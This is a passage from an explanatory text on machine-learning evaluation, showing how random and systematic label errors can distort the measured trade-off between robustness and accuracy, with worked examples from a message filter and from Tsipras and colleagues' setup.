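|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95% | 50% | 2% | 86% | 45.2% |
| Robust training | 85% | 70% | 8% | 78% | 63.8% |

Robustness lowers average accuracy by 10 points, though the measured drop is only 8, and the 20-point gain it brings is measured as 18.6. Random label errors make this trade-off look better than it is because they shrink the measured drop by a larger fraction than the measured gain.

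Label errors that follow a pattern can do the opposite. In the newsletter example with 10,000 test messages, suppose that 200 newsletters that A gets wrong and B gets right are mislabeled with A's prediction. A's measured error falls from 4.8% to 2.8%, and B's rises from 5.5% to 7.5%. The apparent loss in accuracy from choosing B grows from 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The measured error on newsletters becomes 10% for A and 30% for B, the reverse of the true rates, although only 2% of the labels are wrong.

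Even the unavoidable conflict of Tsipras and colleagues could be an illusion of this kind. Suppose the strong feature always shows the true class, people record the wrong label 5% of the time, and the weak features come from the labelling process, so they follow the recorded label rather than the true class. The features and recorded labels have the same distribution as in the original example. A classifier that agrees with 99% of the recorded labels predicts the true class at most 96% of the time. The robust classifier agrees with only 95% of the recorded labels but always predicts the true class.

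A developer can measure the loss in ordinary accuracy without relabelling the whole test set. When two classifiers classify an input the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the inputs where they disagree. Filters A and B disagree on at most 1,030 of the 10,000 messages, so correct labels for those messages are enough to compute the exact difference on this test set.
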